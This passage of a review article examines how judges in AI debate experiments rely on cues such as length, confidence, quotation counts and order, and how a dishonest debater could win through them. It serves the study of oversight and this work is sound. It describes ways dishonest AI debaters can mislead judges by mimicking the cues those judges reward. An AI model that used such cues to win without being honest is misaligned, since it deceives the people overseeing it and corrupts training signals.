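# The behavioral cues judges use to pick a winner in AI debates

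## How AI debates are judged and where cues come in

AI debate is a form of scalable oversight, which attempts to keep supervision reliable when an AI system is more capable than its supervisor. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so a judge who could not have found the right answer alone may recognize it after an equally informed opponent has attacked the wrong one.

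A judge who cannot check a debater's claims can still see how the debater argues. One debater may write more, quote more or sound more confident, while the other admits a weak point. These features are cues, which a judge can use without checking the argument, and they sometimes decide the verdict. Whether this does harm depends on whether the cue tends to go with the right answer.

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

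*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and the judge leans toward Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge only has to assess the one line of argument that two capable opponents chose to argue about, rather than everything for or against each destination.

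AI debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They called the claim empirical, so it may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Part of the case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm H (its running time grows polynomially with the size of the question) takes the judge's place. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If a single agent may give it a supporting argument to check, it can settle those in NP. If two agents alternate, the outcome for a question q is the value of the formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). The formula is true if there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a rejoinder, and so on, after which H accepts. With polynomially many turns and perfect play on both sides, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE,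 a class that contains both P and NP.

The theorem lets the designer choose a judging procedure H that suits the problem, but no one can choose how a human judge reacts to a long or confident speech. A judge who tends to favor the longer speech is in effect using a different H, and the optimal strategy under that H is to write at length.

The first experiment could not test this, because its judge was an image classifier. Two agents looked at a handwritten digit, claimed different digits, and took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images when the debaters chose the pixels. Neither debater could lie about a pixel or use eloquence to make it more convincing. Irving and colleagues had no data on human judges, but they worried that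 people may assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a judge may go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that another of the speaker's points was misleading.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Irving and co-authors (2025) set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its company's work. One of their four claims is that good performance in the debate game implies a mostly honest system. Cues threaten this claim because a system that wins on them performs well without being honest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines the use of debate to produce training labels. A weaker judge reads a critic's argument about a stronger model's answer, then decides whether the answer deserves a reward. If a cue decides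 the verdict, it also affects what the stronger model learns.

There is some evidence that debate is useful for oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four oversight games, including debate. They estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is rated 400 points above the overseer on an Elo scale, the kind used to rate chess players. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and at most 13.5% of the time in the other three games. In most of their debate tasks, stronger models were better judges, but stronger debaters did not win more often.

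### The two experiments behind most of the evidence

Most of what researchers know about cues in debate comes from two experiments with the same basic design. Both used hard questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading comprehension questions about long texts. Most readers got these questions wrong when they had 45 seconds with the text, but readers with unlimited time got them right. The texts are old science fiction stories, which the debaters read and the judge does not. This stands in for the gap in knowledge between an advanced AI system and its overseer. Because the stories are fiction, the judge can almost never know the answer from elsewhere. Each question comes with two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

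In the 2018 game, the agents choose what to argue for and may both choose the same thing, but here the experimenters assign the sides. The *honest debater* is the one assigned to defend the correct answer, whether or not everything it says is true, and the *dishonest debater* is the one assigned to defend the incorrect answer.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns with the judge. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the interface highlighted so the judge knew they were verbatim. The judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer at every turn, and decided when to end the debate. The judge's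 score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round.

The comparison condition, *consultancy*, gives the judge a single expert, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The expert gets twice the space, so each round contains as much argument as in debate, but there is no opponent to object. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of the common practice of training a model on human ratings of its answers.

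With human experts arguing, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 (the version with a 32,000-token context window) replaced the experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference well within chance. This is probably because GPT-4 was less effective at deceiving judges. Human consultants assigned the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4. How well debate compares with consultancy thus depends partly on how persuasively the dishonest side argues.

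Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with large language models. In the main condition, GPT-4-Turbo played both sides. It drafted 16 candidates for each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. Debates ran for three rounds. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story word for word, and judges were instructed to trust only verified quotes. Human judges reached 88% accuracy in debate and 78% in consultancy, while LLM judges reached 76% and 54%. Without any expert, humans reached 60% and the models 48%, which is no better than guessing.

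Khan and colleagues designed their debates to limit the influence of some cues. They knew that LLM judges favor longer arguments and are sensitive to which argument comes first, so they limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300, and showed the LLM judge every debate twice, with the order of the debaters reversed the second time. Any effect of length in their transcripts therefore remained despite a strict cap. The verified quotes also mattered because, as Khan and colleagues concede, a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

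Both experiments are outdated as tests of what AI debaters can do, because GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo are several generations old. The newest study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Its debates concern little-known scientific and technological developments instead of a hidden story, so judges are at a disadvantage only because they don't know the subject. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among LLM judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. The human gain is real, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after debate, far more often than in the QuALITY experiments, where judges had verified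 text to rely on.

### The same argument, written twice

Suppose that a debate concerns a story in which a pilot named Oren refuses to land. The honest debater has to argue that the landing gear was damaged, and the dishonest debater that a mining company bribed him. The dishonest debater points out that Oren met a company agent the night before and left with a full wallet. The honest debater might answer:

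> The money was wages, because the agent counts it out as "flying pay for six weeks". Oren turns back only after the gear light fails.

Or the honest debater might answer:

> The bribery story is flatly and demonstrably wrong, and the text leaves no room for doubt. The money was wages and nothing but wages: the agent counts it out as "flying pay for six weeks", which is to say "flying pay", owed to Oren "for six weeks" of work. And it is beyond all question that Oren turns back only after the gear light fails, not a moment before.

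Both replies give an innocent explanation of the money and a reason for turning back, and both support them with the same line of the story. That is their *content*, what the argument would establish for a judge who examined it. The longer reply has three quotes instead of one, is nearly three times as long and sounds much more certain. If it wins more often, these cues are the reason. The dishonest debater could also have added them to its argument about the wallet without having a better case.

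Cues and content are harder to separate in real transcripts. If the two extra quotes had come from other pages, say from a mechanic's report on the gear, they would have been new evidence, and a judge would have been right to give them weight. A quotation can therefore sway a judge both through what it shows, which is content, and by adding to the number of quotations, which is a cue. The same goes for length, because a debater with more to point out needs more words. To learn whether a judge responds to the cue, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the content fixed, as in the two replies above.

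### Why a judge would go by cues

Social psychologists have a well-tested account of when people rely on cues. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of dealing with a persuasive message. In systematic processing, people check whether the arguments support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule to something easy to notice, such as the speaker's expertise or likability. The rule saves effort, but it leads people to accept or reject some conclusions that they would have judged differently after a closer look.

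In her first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator argued for a position most of them disliked. He gave either two or six arguments and came across as either fond or contemptuous of undergraduates. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and his likability made no difference to them. Students who expected to discuss something else were more persuaded when he was likable, regardless of how many arguments he gave.

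In that experiment, the number of arguments counted as content. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015), a later statement of the model, lists it among the cues, next to the rule of thumb that "argument length equals argument strength". The psychologists, too, found that the same feature can be content or a cue, depending on how the reader uses it.

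Chaiken and Ledgerwood also name two conditions for careful thinking: a person has to want to do it and be able to. Debate judges mostly want to, and those in the study by Michael and colleagues competed on a leaderboard. But they lack the ability by design, because a judge who could read the story would not need debaters. Asking for more evidence also lowers a judge's score. Under the scoring rule above, a judge who already gives the correct answer 90% has to reach about 93% to make up for the penalty for one more round. According to the model, people stop thinking once they feel as confident as they want to be, and a fluent speech with plenty of quotes can make them feel that way before the evidence justifies it. Some of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues later classified did depend on style.

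*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sorted human judges' written explanations by the kind of reasoning in them. Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence were right more often, though the groups were small. But no kind of reasoning protected judges from the biases under study, so a judge can cite evidence in good faith and still be swayed by one of them.

All of this psychology concerns people. An LLM judge does not get tired or bored, and whether it uses the same cues has to be measured. Khan and colleagues had to guard against LLM judges' preference for longer arguments, which shows at least that these judges have cues of their own.

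### What to ask of a cue

Relying on a cue can help a judge who cannot read the story, for example if honest debaters really do quote more. Each cue therefore needs two measurements. *Cue reliance* is how much the cue shifts the verdict when the content stays the same. *Cue validity* is how often the debater who shows the cue more strongly is the honest one.

A judge who relied on only one cue would be right exactly as often as the cue is valid. With a validity of 50%, the judge would do no better than chance. With a validity of 60%, the judge would be 28 percentage points less accurate than the human judges of Khan and colleagues, who were right 88% of the time. Judges miss an opportunity when they rely little on a cue with high validity, but a cue with low validity does no harm if they ignore it.

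A cue's validity can also change, because debaters can learn which cues judges reward. *Mimicry* is when a dishonest debater shows a cue because judges reward it. A confident tone is easy to copy, but a dishonest debater can use a verified quote only if the story contains one that supports the wrong answer.

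## How often judges decide by cues, and how a cue's reliability is measured

Researchers can estimate how often cues decide a debate by looking for the cause of each wrong verdict, as Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both did by hand. Style was one of the rarer causes, but this method leaves out every case in which a judge relied on a cue and happened to be right.

### Two tables of wrong verdicts

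Michael and colleagues tagged every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict with the errors that contributed to it. Two of the tags concern cues. The researchers found that the judge had relied on "superficial behaviors" in 13% of the wrong debates and had been persuaded by rhetoric and style in 8%. These percentages fit a total of 24 wrong debates, which would make the counts about three and two. Because a verdict could receive more than one tag, the researchers identified cues as a factor in three to five debates.

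The full name of the tag for superficial behaviors is "Overweights honest debater style". The name suggests that the judge had an idea of how an honest debater argues and trusted whoever matched it.

Khan and colleagues examined their human judges' mistakes in the same way. The judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, or 161 of 953 judgments in total. The percentages in their table are consistent with 57 wrong judgments in debates and 104 in consultancies. None of their categories of mistake covers style. The table below compares the debates that judges got wrong in the two experiments.

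| What contributed to the wrong verdict | Human debaters (24 debates) | GPT-4-Turbo debaters (57 debates) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater made poor use of the evidence | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Number of rounds was fixed |
| Debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 26% |
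| Judge decided on superficial behaviors | 13% | No such category |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | No such category |

The experiment by Khan and colleagues had no category for verdicts decided by tone, so any such verdict had to be classified as something else. Some may have been put in the category for judges who were too trusting, which accounts for 14% of the consultancies that judges got wrong. That works out to about 15 cases. These judges went along with a dishonest consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. Something other than evidence must have convinced them, and it may well have been the way the consultant argued.

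In both experiments, the most common problem was that the honest debater made poor use of the evidence. Cues may still have influenced these verdicts, because a judge who gets little evidence from the honest side has less content to weigh and can be swayed by a cue more easily. Cues may also have influenced the judges who stopped after one round. They had read only two opening statements, neither of which answered the other, and the tag does not record why they were so sure.

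The sample is also very small, at 24 debates. If it were a random sample of wrong verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the true share decided on superficial behaviors would be about 3% to 32% (calculated here).

### Cue use that the tables miss

If judges decide debates by a cue alone and the cue has a validity of 50%, half of their verdicts will be wrong, so five errors would mean ten debates decided by the cue. At a validity of 90%, only one verdict in ten will be wrong, and the same five errors would mean 50 debates, almost a third of the 154 human debates that Michael and colleagues collected. Their table is compatible with either number because it leaves out the correct verdicts that judges reached by a cue.

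One debate printed in full shows how this can happen. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story, sold small arms to some Cubans. The honest debater argued that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. After the opening statements, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability, partly because the honest debater's evidence seemed not to mention arms, which the judge called "a little sketchy". One of the quotations did mention them, and the judge admitted the oversight a turn later. The judge finally gave the correct answer a 99% probability, noting among other things that the dishonest debater had not contested the evidence.

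An opponent's silence is a cue, and it is sensible to use when that opponent knows the story. But because the verdict was right, the error table includes neither this case nor the hasty impression that nearly led the judge to the wrong verdict.

The tables also depend on what judges wrote about their own decisions. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges explained their verdicts on a feedback form after learning the correct answer. People who have just learned they were wrong will look for a flaw in their reasoning, and may find one that had little to do with their decision. The four researchers who did the error analysis had also debated and judged in the experiment, which helped them understand the transcripts but meant they were not outsiders.

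Khan and colleagues avoided the problem of hindsight because their judges received no feedback after initial training. However, they had selected the judges partly for the quality of their explanations, and people who explain well can give a good reason even for a verdict they based on a cue.

Research on lying shows that such explanations can be far from the truth. When researchers ask people how they recognize a liar, the most common answer is that liars avoid eye contact. In one survey, this was the most common answer in 51 of 58 countries. Yet people hardly use this cue when they judge whether someone is lying. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) combined the results of many experiments and found a correlation of only −.15 between a speaker's eye contact and people's judgments that the speaker was lying. These judgments correlated more strongly with impressions that the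 speaker was incompetent (.59) or ambivalent (.49).

The same could be true of judges who explain a debate verdict, including those who told Khan and colleagues that they relied mostly on quotes. Their explanations are evidence of what they noticed, but to find out what influenced their verdicts, researchers have to compare the verdicts with the debaters' behavior.

### Brunswik's lens model

Psychology's standard method for making this comparison is the *lens model*, which goes back to Egon Brunswik's work in the 1940s and 1950s. In this model, a person has to infer something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a speaker is lying, from cues that are only loosely connected to it. A diagram of the model has the speaker on the left, the judge on the right and the cues between them, like a lens.

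A cue's validity is its correlation with the truth, and its utilization is its correlation with the judgment. In lie detection, for example, Hartwig and Bond report that the number of details in a message has a correlation of −.20 with deception and −.37 with people's judgments of deception. Liars tend to give fewer details, and people take a lack of detail as a sign of lying, so this cue helps them judge correctly.

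For AI debates, the left side of the lens connects each cue to the honest debater, and the right side connects it to the verdict. A cue can have a strong connection on one side and none on the other. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches. The software hid this difference from judges by withholding both speeches until both debaters had submitted them, so judges could not rely on writing time even though it was still a sign of dishonesty.

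Later psychologists turned Brunswik's model into an equation:

r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Rₑ is how well the measured cues, taken together, predict the truth, and Rₛ is how well they predict the judgments. G is how closely these two sets of predictions agree. C is the correlation between the part of the truth and the part of the judgments that the cues leave unexplained.

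The first term of the equation is the accuracy a judge gets from the measured cues, and the second is the accuracy from everything else, including the content of the arguments. In an invented example, a judge has Rₑ = 0.3, Rₛ = 0.4, G = 0.9 and C = 0.7. The cues contribute 0.11 to the judge's accuracy and everything else contributes 0.61, for a total of 0.72. If each answer is correct half of the time and wins half of the time, a correlation of 0.72 means the judge is right in 86% of debates. Human judges in the two main experiments were right about that often (84% and 88%), so they could have relied on cues to some extent even though most of their accuracy came from content.

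If the cues hardly predict who is honest, teaching judges to use them better would do almost nothing for the judges' accuracy. The teaching would raise G, but Rₑ would be close to zero, which would keep the first term of the equation close to zero too.

### When a cue should outweigh the argument

Suppose that a judge has read a debate between A and B and, going only by the content, considers A the likelier honest debater, at odds of 3 to 2. But B shows a certain cue more strongly, and the judge believes that the cue has a validity of 70%. The cue alone would favor B at odds of 7 to 3. If the cue and the content are independent evidence about who is honest, the judge can multiply the odds:

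odds for B = 2/3 × 7/3 = 14/9

This makes B more likely to be the honest debater, with odds of 14 to 9, or a probability of 61%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a judge can have a good reason to vote for the debater with the weaker argument.

Now suppose the judge is wrong about the cue and its true validity is 50%. The cue's odds are then 1 to 1, so the overall odds stay at 3 to 2 in favor of A. Over many such debates, the judge would be right 40% of the time by following the cue and voting for B, and 60% of the time by ignoring it and voting for A.

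If the content favors A at odds of 3 to 2, a cue favoring B needs a validity above 60% to justify a vote for B. The required validity rises as the content favors A more strongly, so at 9 to 1 the cue would need a validity above 90%. A judge should therefore ignore the cues in most debates where one side clearly has the better evidence, unless the cues are highly valid.

Multiplying the odds is wrong if the cue and the content overlap. A judge who has already considered what each of B's quotations proves, and then gives B extra credit for having many of them, is counting some of the same evidence twice. This would be a mistake even if debaters with more quotations were honest more often, because the quotations may be why the content favored them.

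### Counting cues in transcripts and rewriting arguments

In principle, researchers can easily measure a cue's validity by counting how often it favors the correct answer in debates where they know that answer. The result may not hold once debaters learn to copy the cue.

Judges' reliance on a cue is harder to measure. One method is to calculate the correlation between the cue and the verdict in unaltered debate transcripts. This correlation is the utilization coefficient in the lens model. It does not isolate reliance, because several other factors can produce the same correlation.

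The most important confounder is the quality of the argument. Honest debaters usually have more evidence to work with, so they may both quote more and deserve to win more often. Even a judge who considered only what the quotations proved would then seem to favor debaters who quote more. Analyzing honest and dishonest debaters separately helps, but it may not remove the problem, because a skilled debater on either side may both find better evidence and write with more confidence.

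While developing their debaters, Khan and colleagues tried a method in which a model criticized a draft argument and the criticism was used to revise it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether they won because they were better or because they were longer.

The judge can also influence the cue. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters saw the judge's probabilities and comments after every round, so a losing debater could respond by quoting more or changing tone. If losing debaters quote more, the correlation between quotations and winning will be too low, and could be negative even if each quotation helped. The judge also decided when to end the debate, so a doubtful judge would produce a longer debate with more quotations. Analyzing only the opening statements avoids both problems, because the debaters wrote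 them before the judge had reacted.

Cues are also correlated. A longer argument, for example, has room for more details and quotations, so an analysis that measures only one of these three cues will mix its effect with those of the other two. Separating the effects takes many debates, and 154 is a small sample when only about 24 of the verdicts were wrong.

Michael and colleagues released their debates as a dataset, so other researchers can count cues in them. Khan and colleagues used 569 samples from it to train GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge. The model became more accurate when they trained it to predict the correct answer, but less accurate when they trained it to imitate the human judges' reasoning. The improvement suggests that the transcripts contain some signs of the honest side that the model had not been using. These signs could be cues or content, but the model may instead have only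 become better at the format of the task.

The other method is to rewrite an argument so that only the cue changes, as in the two replies about Oren. The researcher shows the versions to different judges, against the same opposing argument, and compares how often each version wins. If, to use invented numbers again, the original wins 50% of the time and a more confident version wins 58%, the difference of 8 percentage points is the judges' reliance on confidence in that debate. The quality of the evidence and the skill of the debater cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in both versions.

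Khan and colleagues used a simple form of this method when they showed LLM judges each debate twice with the order reversed. The arguments were the same, so any change in the verdict had to come from the order. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most sensitive to order, while human judges were hardly affected in debates. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict and was still more than 98% confident. Since the honest debater is equally likely to be in either position, order has a validity of 50%, and relying on it can only make a judge less accurate.

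Most cues are harder to vary than order. Replacing "Oren may have been paid" with "Oren was certainly paid" makes the argument sound more confident, but it also changes the claim, and a judge who prefers the careful version may be right. The researcher has to check that the two versions would establish the same thing, ideally by having people who know the story compare them.

The opponent also does not get to reply to a rewritten argument. In a live debate, an opponent might point out that a debater had used the same quotation three times, and the advantage could disappear. Rewriting cannot measure a cue's validity, because the researcher decides which debater shows the cue. A study of a cue therefore needs natural debates to find out whether the cue goes with honesty, and rewritten ones to find out whether it sways judges.

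### What research on lie detection found

Psychologists have studied cues more thoroughly in lie detection than in almost any other area. In a typical experiment, some students tell the truth about their opinions or about something they witnessed, and others lie. Researchers code the students' behavior, then show recordings to other people, who judge which statements are lies. The researchers can then measure both sides of the lens model, which are how strongly each behavior correlates with actual lying and with the judgments.

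*Cues to deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues relate to lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming than people telling the truth, told less compelling stories, seemed more tense, and made a worse impression. But many behaviors had only a weak connection to lying or no detectable one. Hartwig and Bond note in their summary of the findings that neither avoiding eye contact nor fidgeting is a valid sign of lying.

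The number of details, with its correlation of −.20, is a weak cue. A random truthful message would have more details than a random deceptive one about 61% of the time (calculated from the correlation, assuming that the number of details follows a bell curve). In the example with A and B, a cue this weak would only just overturn odds of 3 to 2.

Even these estimates may be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, a later reanalysis of the field, used simulations to show that publication bias and small studies can greatly inflate a cue's apparent strength. If researchers test many cues on few people and journals mostly publish results for the ones that seem to work, some useless cues will look strong. The same could happen with AI debates, where researchers can count dozens of features in a few hundred transcripts.

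People do not detect lies very well from cues this weak. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

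People may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong cues, or because the right cues reveal little. Hartwig and Bond used the lens model to decide between these explanations. If people relied on the wrong cues, the cues that make someone seem dishonest should differ from those that go with actual lying. But the two sets matched quite well, with correlations of .59 and .72 in two separate analyses. When Hartwig and Bond combined cues into predictions, the behavior that predicted lying very closely matched the behavior that predicted suspicion. They concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that accuracy is low mainly because the cues are weak.

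They also concluded that telling people which cues are valid should help less than making liars and truth tellers behave more differently, for example by changing how they are questioned.

### How much of this applies to written debates

The exact numbers from lie-detection studies do not carry over to written debates. A judge who reads a debate cannot use voice, posture or facial expression, which make up many of the cues psychologists have studied, but can still use length, detail, plausibility and logical structure. The loss may be small, since Bond and DePaulo found that people were better at judging lies they could hear than lies they could only see.

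Honesty also means something different in a debate than in lie detection, where the truth teller reports what they believe and the liar reports something false. A dishonest debater can argue for the wrong answer using only true statements, by choosing which parts of the story to mention. Honest debaters sometimes say false things, and Michael and colleagues found that this contributed to 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, because the opponent exposed the false statement. Both debaters also want to win, so both have a reason to sound convincing. In lie detection experiments, people who were motivated to be believed appeared more deceptive, which would make it harder to tell two motivated debaters apart.

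Debate judges have an advantage because they cannot believe both debaters and have to compare them, but comparison alone would not help much. Under a standard model of how people tell two signals apart, someone who recognizes 61% of truths and 47% of lies would pick the truth teller from a pair about 56% of the time (calculated from those two rates). Debate judges did far better than that in the two main experiments. Unless cues in debates are much stronger than cues to lying, most of the judges' success must have come from the evidence and the arguments.

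The opponent makes much of this evidence available. The most common reason human judges reached a wrong verdict in consultancy was that they failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This contributed to 52% of the wrong consultancies in Michael and colleagues' study and 74% in Khan and colleagues' study. In debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, and the dishonest debater then has to explain it or ignore it. An opponent thus increases the difference between how honest and dishonest debaters behave, which is what Hartwig and Bond recommended for lie detection.

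Their more encouraging finding, that people mostly rely on the right cues, is less certain to apply to AI debates. People have a lifetime of experience with human liars, but little or none with language models that argue for an assigned answer. A model may write just as fluently and give just as many details when it is wrong. LLM judges could do even worse, since their preferences for longer arguments and for certain positions come from training, and no one chose those preferences to help identify honest debaters.

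Judges can learn, however. Those in the experiment by Michael and colleagues saw the correct answer after each debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. One of their tips for judging GPT-4 was to ask about the answer it was not defending, because its reply often revealed when it was defending the wrong one. This was useful advice about GPT-4 in 2023, but a debater with more practice defending wrong answers might not make the same mistake, and a judge who still trusted the cue would then be easier to fool.

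## Number of quotes

Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges after running four of their preliminary experiments. Of the 21 judges, 16 responded, and 13 of those (81%) said they mostly rely on quotes to decide debates. The judges had been told to trust only verified quotes, so their answers may partly reflect that instruction. Khan and colleagues also told debaters to point out when an opponent had offered no direct quotes, which gave judges another reason to look for them.

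Judges can rely on quotes in different ways, however. A careful judge reads each quotation and asks what it proves, while a hurried one may go by the software's "verified" mark or notice only that one speech has four quotations and the other has one. An experimenter could test whether judges count quotations by cutting one long quotation into three short ones, which raises the number without adding evidence, and seeing whether the argument wins more often. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues ran that test, so the evidence on this cue is indirect. It concerns three separate matters: how many quotes a debater gives, whether they are genuine, and whether they bear on the claim in dispute.

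### What the verification mark guarantees

Khan and colleagues' verification tool ignored punctuation and capitalization but otherwise required an exact match. It checked only text that debaters had tagged as quotations, and judges were supposed to treat untagged quotations as unverified.

A match shows only that the quoted words appear in the story. Suppose the story about the pilot Oren contains the sentence "Nobody at the depot believed that the company had paid Oren to turn back." A debater who quotes only "the company had paid Oren to turn back" gets the mark, and so does one who quotes a character who is lying. An honest debater who gets one word of a quotation wrong doesn't get the mark.

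Human judges seem to have taken the mark seriously, sometimes to the honest side's disadvantage. An honest consultant's use of unverified quotes contributed to the judge's error in about three consultancies, or 3% of those that judges got wrong.

LLM judges were less strict. Khan and colleagues found that they sometimes trusted unverified quotes even though they were instructed not to. Researchers have seen similar behavior outside debate. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which fake references swayed both LLM and human judges. According to the literature review in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), appeals to authority raise LLM judges' scores even when the prompt is designed to counteract them.

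Asking an LLM judge what it relied on would not reveal the problem. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad (2025) labeled the answers in each pair as the work of an expert, an ordinary person or a language model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the answers labeled as an expert's, but their justifications almost never mentioned the labels and cited the content's quality instead.

### Do people count citations?

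Research on citations comes closer to measuring whether people count. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a website where people put questions to two anonymous AI models with web access and voted for the answer they preferred. The researchers analyzed more than 12,000 votes with a model of this form:

P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · d)

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two AI models, and d is the normalized difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations. The feature's weight is γ, which was 0.209 for the number of citations. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. If the two models are equally strong, a difference of one unit in favor of A raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 55% (calculated here).

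Voters hardly distinguished supporting citations from irrelevant ones. For about 800 conversations, an LLM checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. These are correlations, and an answer with more citations may also be better researched. People also voted for the answer they liked, which may not be the correct one.

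Researchers reacted differently in *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. Its first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The number of citations had a weight of only 0.039 with these voters. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradicting ones had a weight of −0.154, so a bad citation hurt an answer about as much as a good one helped it. Both models in a comparison worked from the same retrieved passages, so more citations did not mean a wider search.

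Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and found that a high number of citations even counted slightly against an answer. Their analysis controlled for the length of the answer, its unique content and the diversity of its citations. They measured diversity as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different sources have a diversity of 2 bits. Eight citations spread evenly over the same four sources also have a diversity of 2 bits, although there are twice as many of them. At a fixed level of diversity, then, additional citations are largely repetition. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, and the same increase in diversity raised it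 by 1.8 points.

Hou and colleagues also gave the comparisons to four LLM judges, which could not open the sources. All four rewarded diversity more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. But LLM judges apparently have no common preference for more citations. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained to compare answers, and by 2.1 points with Llama, and had no clear effect with Gemma or Qwen.

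Even on scientific questions, people can favor the answer with more citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes votes on literature reviews in which answers with more citations consistently did better. They often beat answers that cited a few well-chosen works, even when those answers interpreted the works more thoughtfully. Whether the number of citations sways people therefore seems to depend on who is judging and how closely they look at the sources. A debate judge can check less than a researcher who opens a cited paper, because the judge can read a verified quotation but not the pages around it.

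### Debates with only quotes or only arguments

The strongest evidence that quotes help judges comes from an experiment in which Khan and colleagues restricted what the debaters could write. In one version they could only quote the story, in another they could only argue in their own words, and in the standard version they could do both. GPT-4-Turbo played every role. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone.

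Khan and colleagues attribute the result to the freedom a dishonest expert has when writing prose. The expert can easily claim that the company bribed Oren, but cannot add a bribe to the story. With quotes alone, the expert has to find a passage that makes the wrong answer look right, and cannot tell the judge how to read it. Khan and colleagues still allowed arguments in their main experiment because people find such debates more natural to read.

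The experiment supports using quoted evidence but not counting quotes, because it applied each restriction to both debaters and never varied how many more quotes one side had than the other. In the debates without quotes, a judge who relied on counting would have had nothing to count. In the debates with quotes alone, counting would have worked only if honest debaters gave more quotes, which is a separate question. The standard debates also had quotes on both sides, yet the judge did worse than with quotes alone. The most likely reason is the arguments that came with the quotes, though these also took up words that the debaters could have used for more evidence.

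### More quotes, but less accurate judges

If more quotation were a good sign of the truth, we might expect judges to do best where experts quote the most. Michael and colleagues measured how many characters of new quotes the judge received per round. The limit was 500 characters in every setting, so two debaters had to share what a consultant could use alone.

| Setting | New quoted characters per round | Share of quoted text that was a repeat | Judge accuracy |
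|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultancy | 402 | 2% | 74% |
| Human debate | 362 | 3% | 84% |
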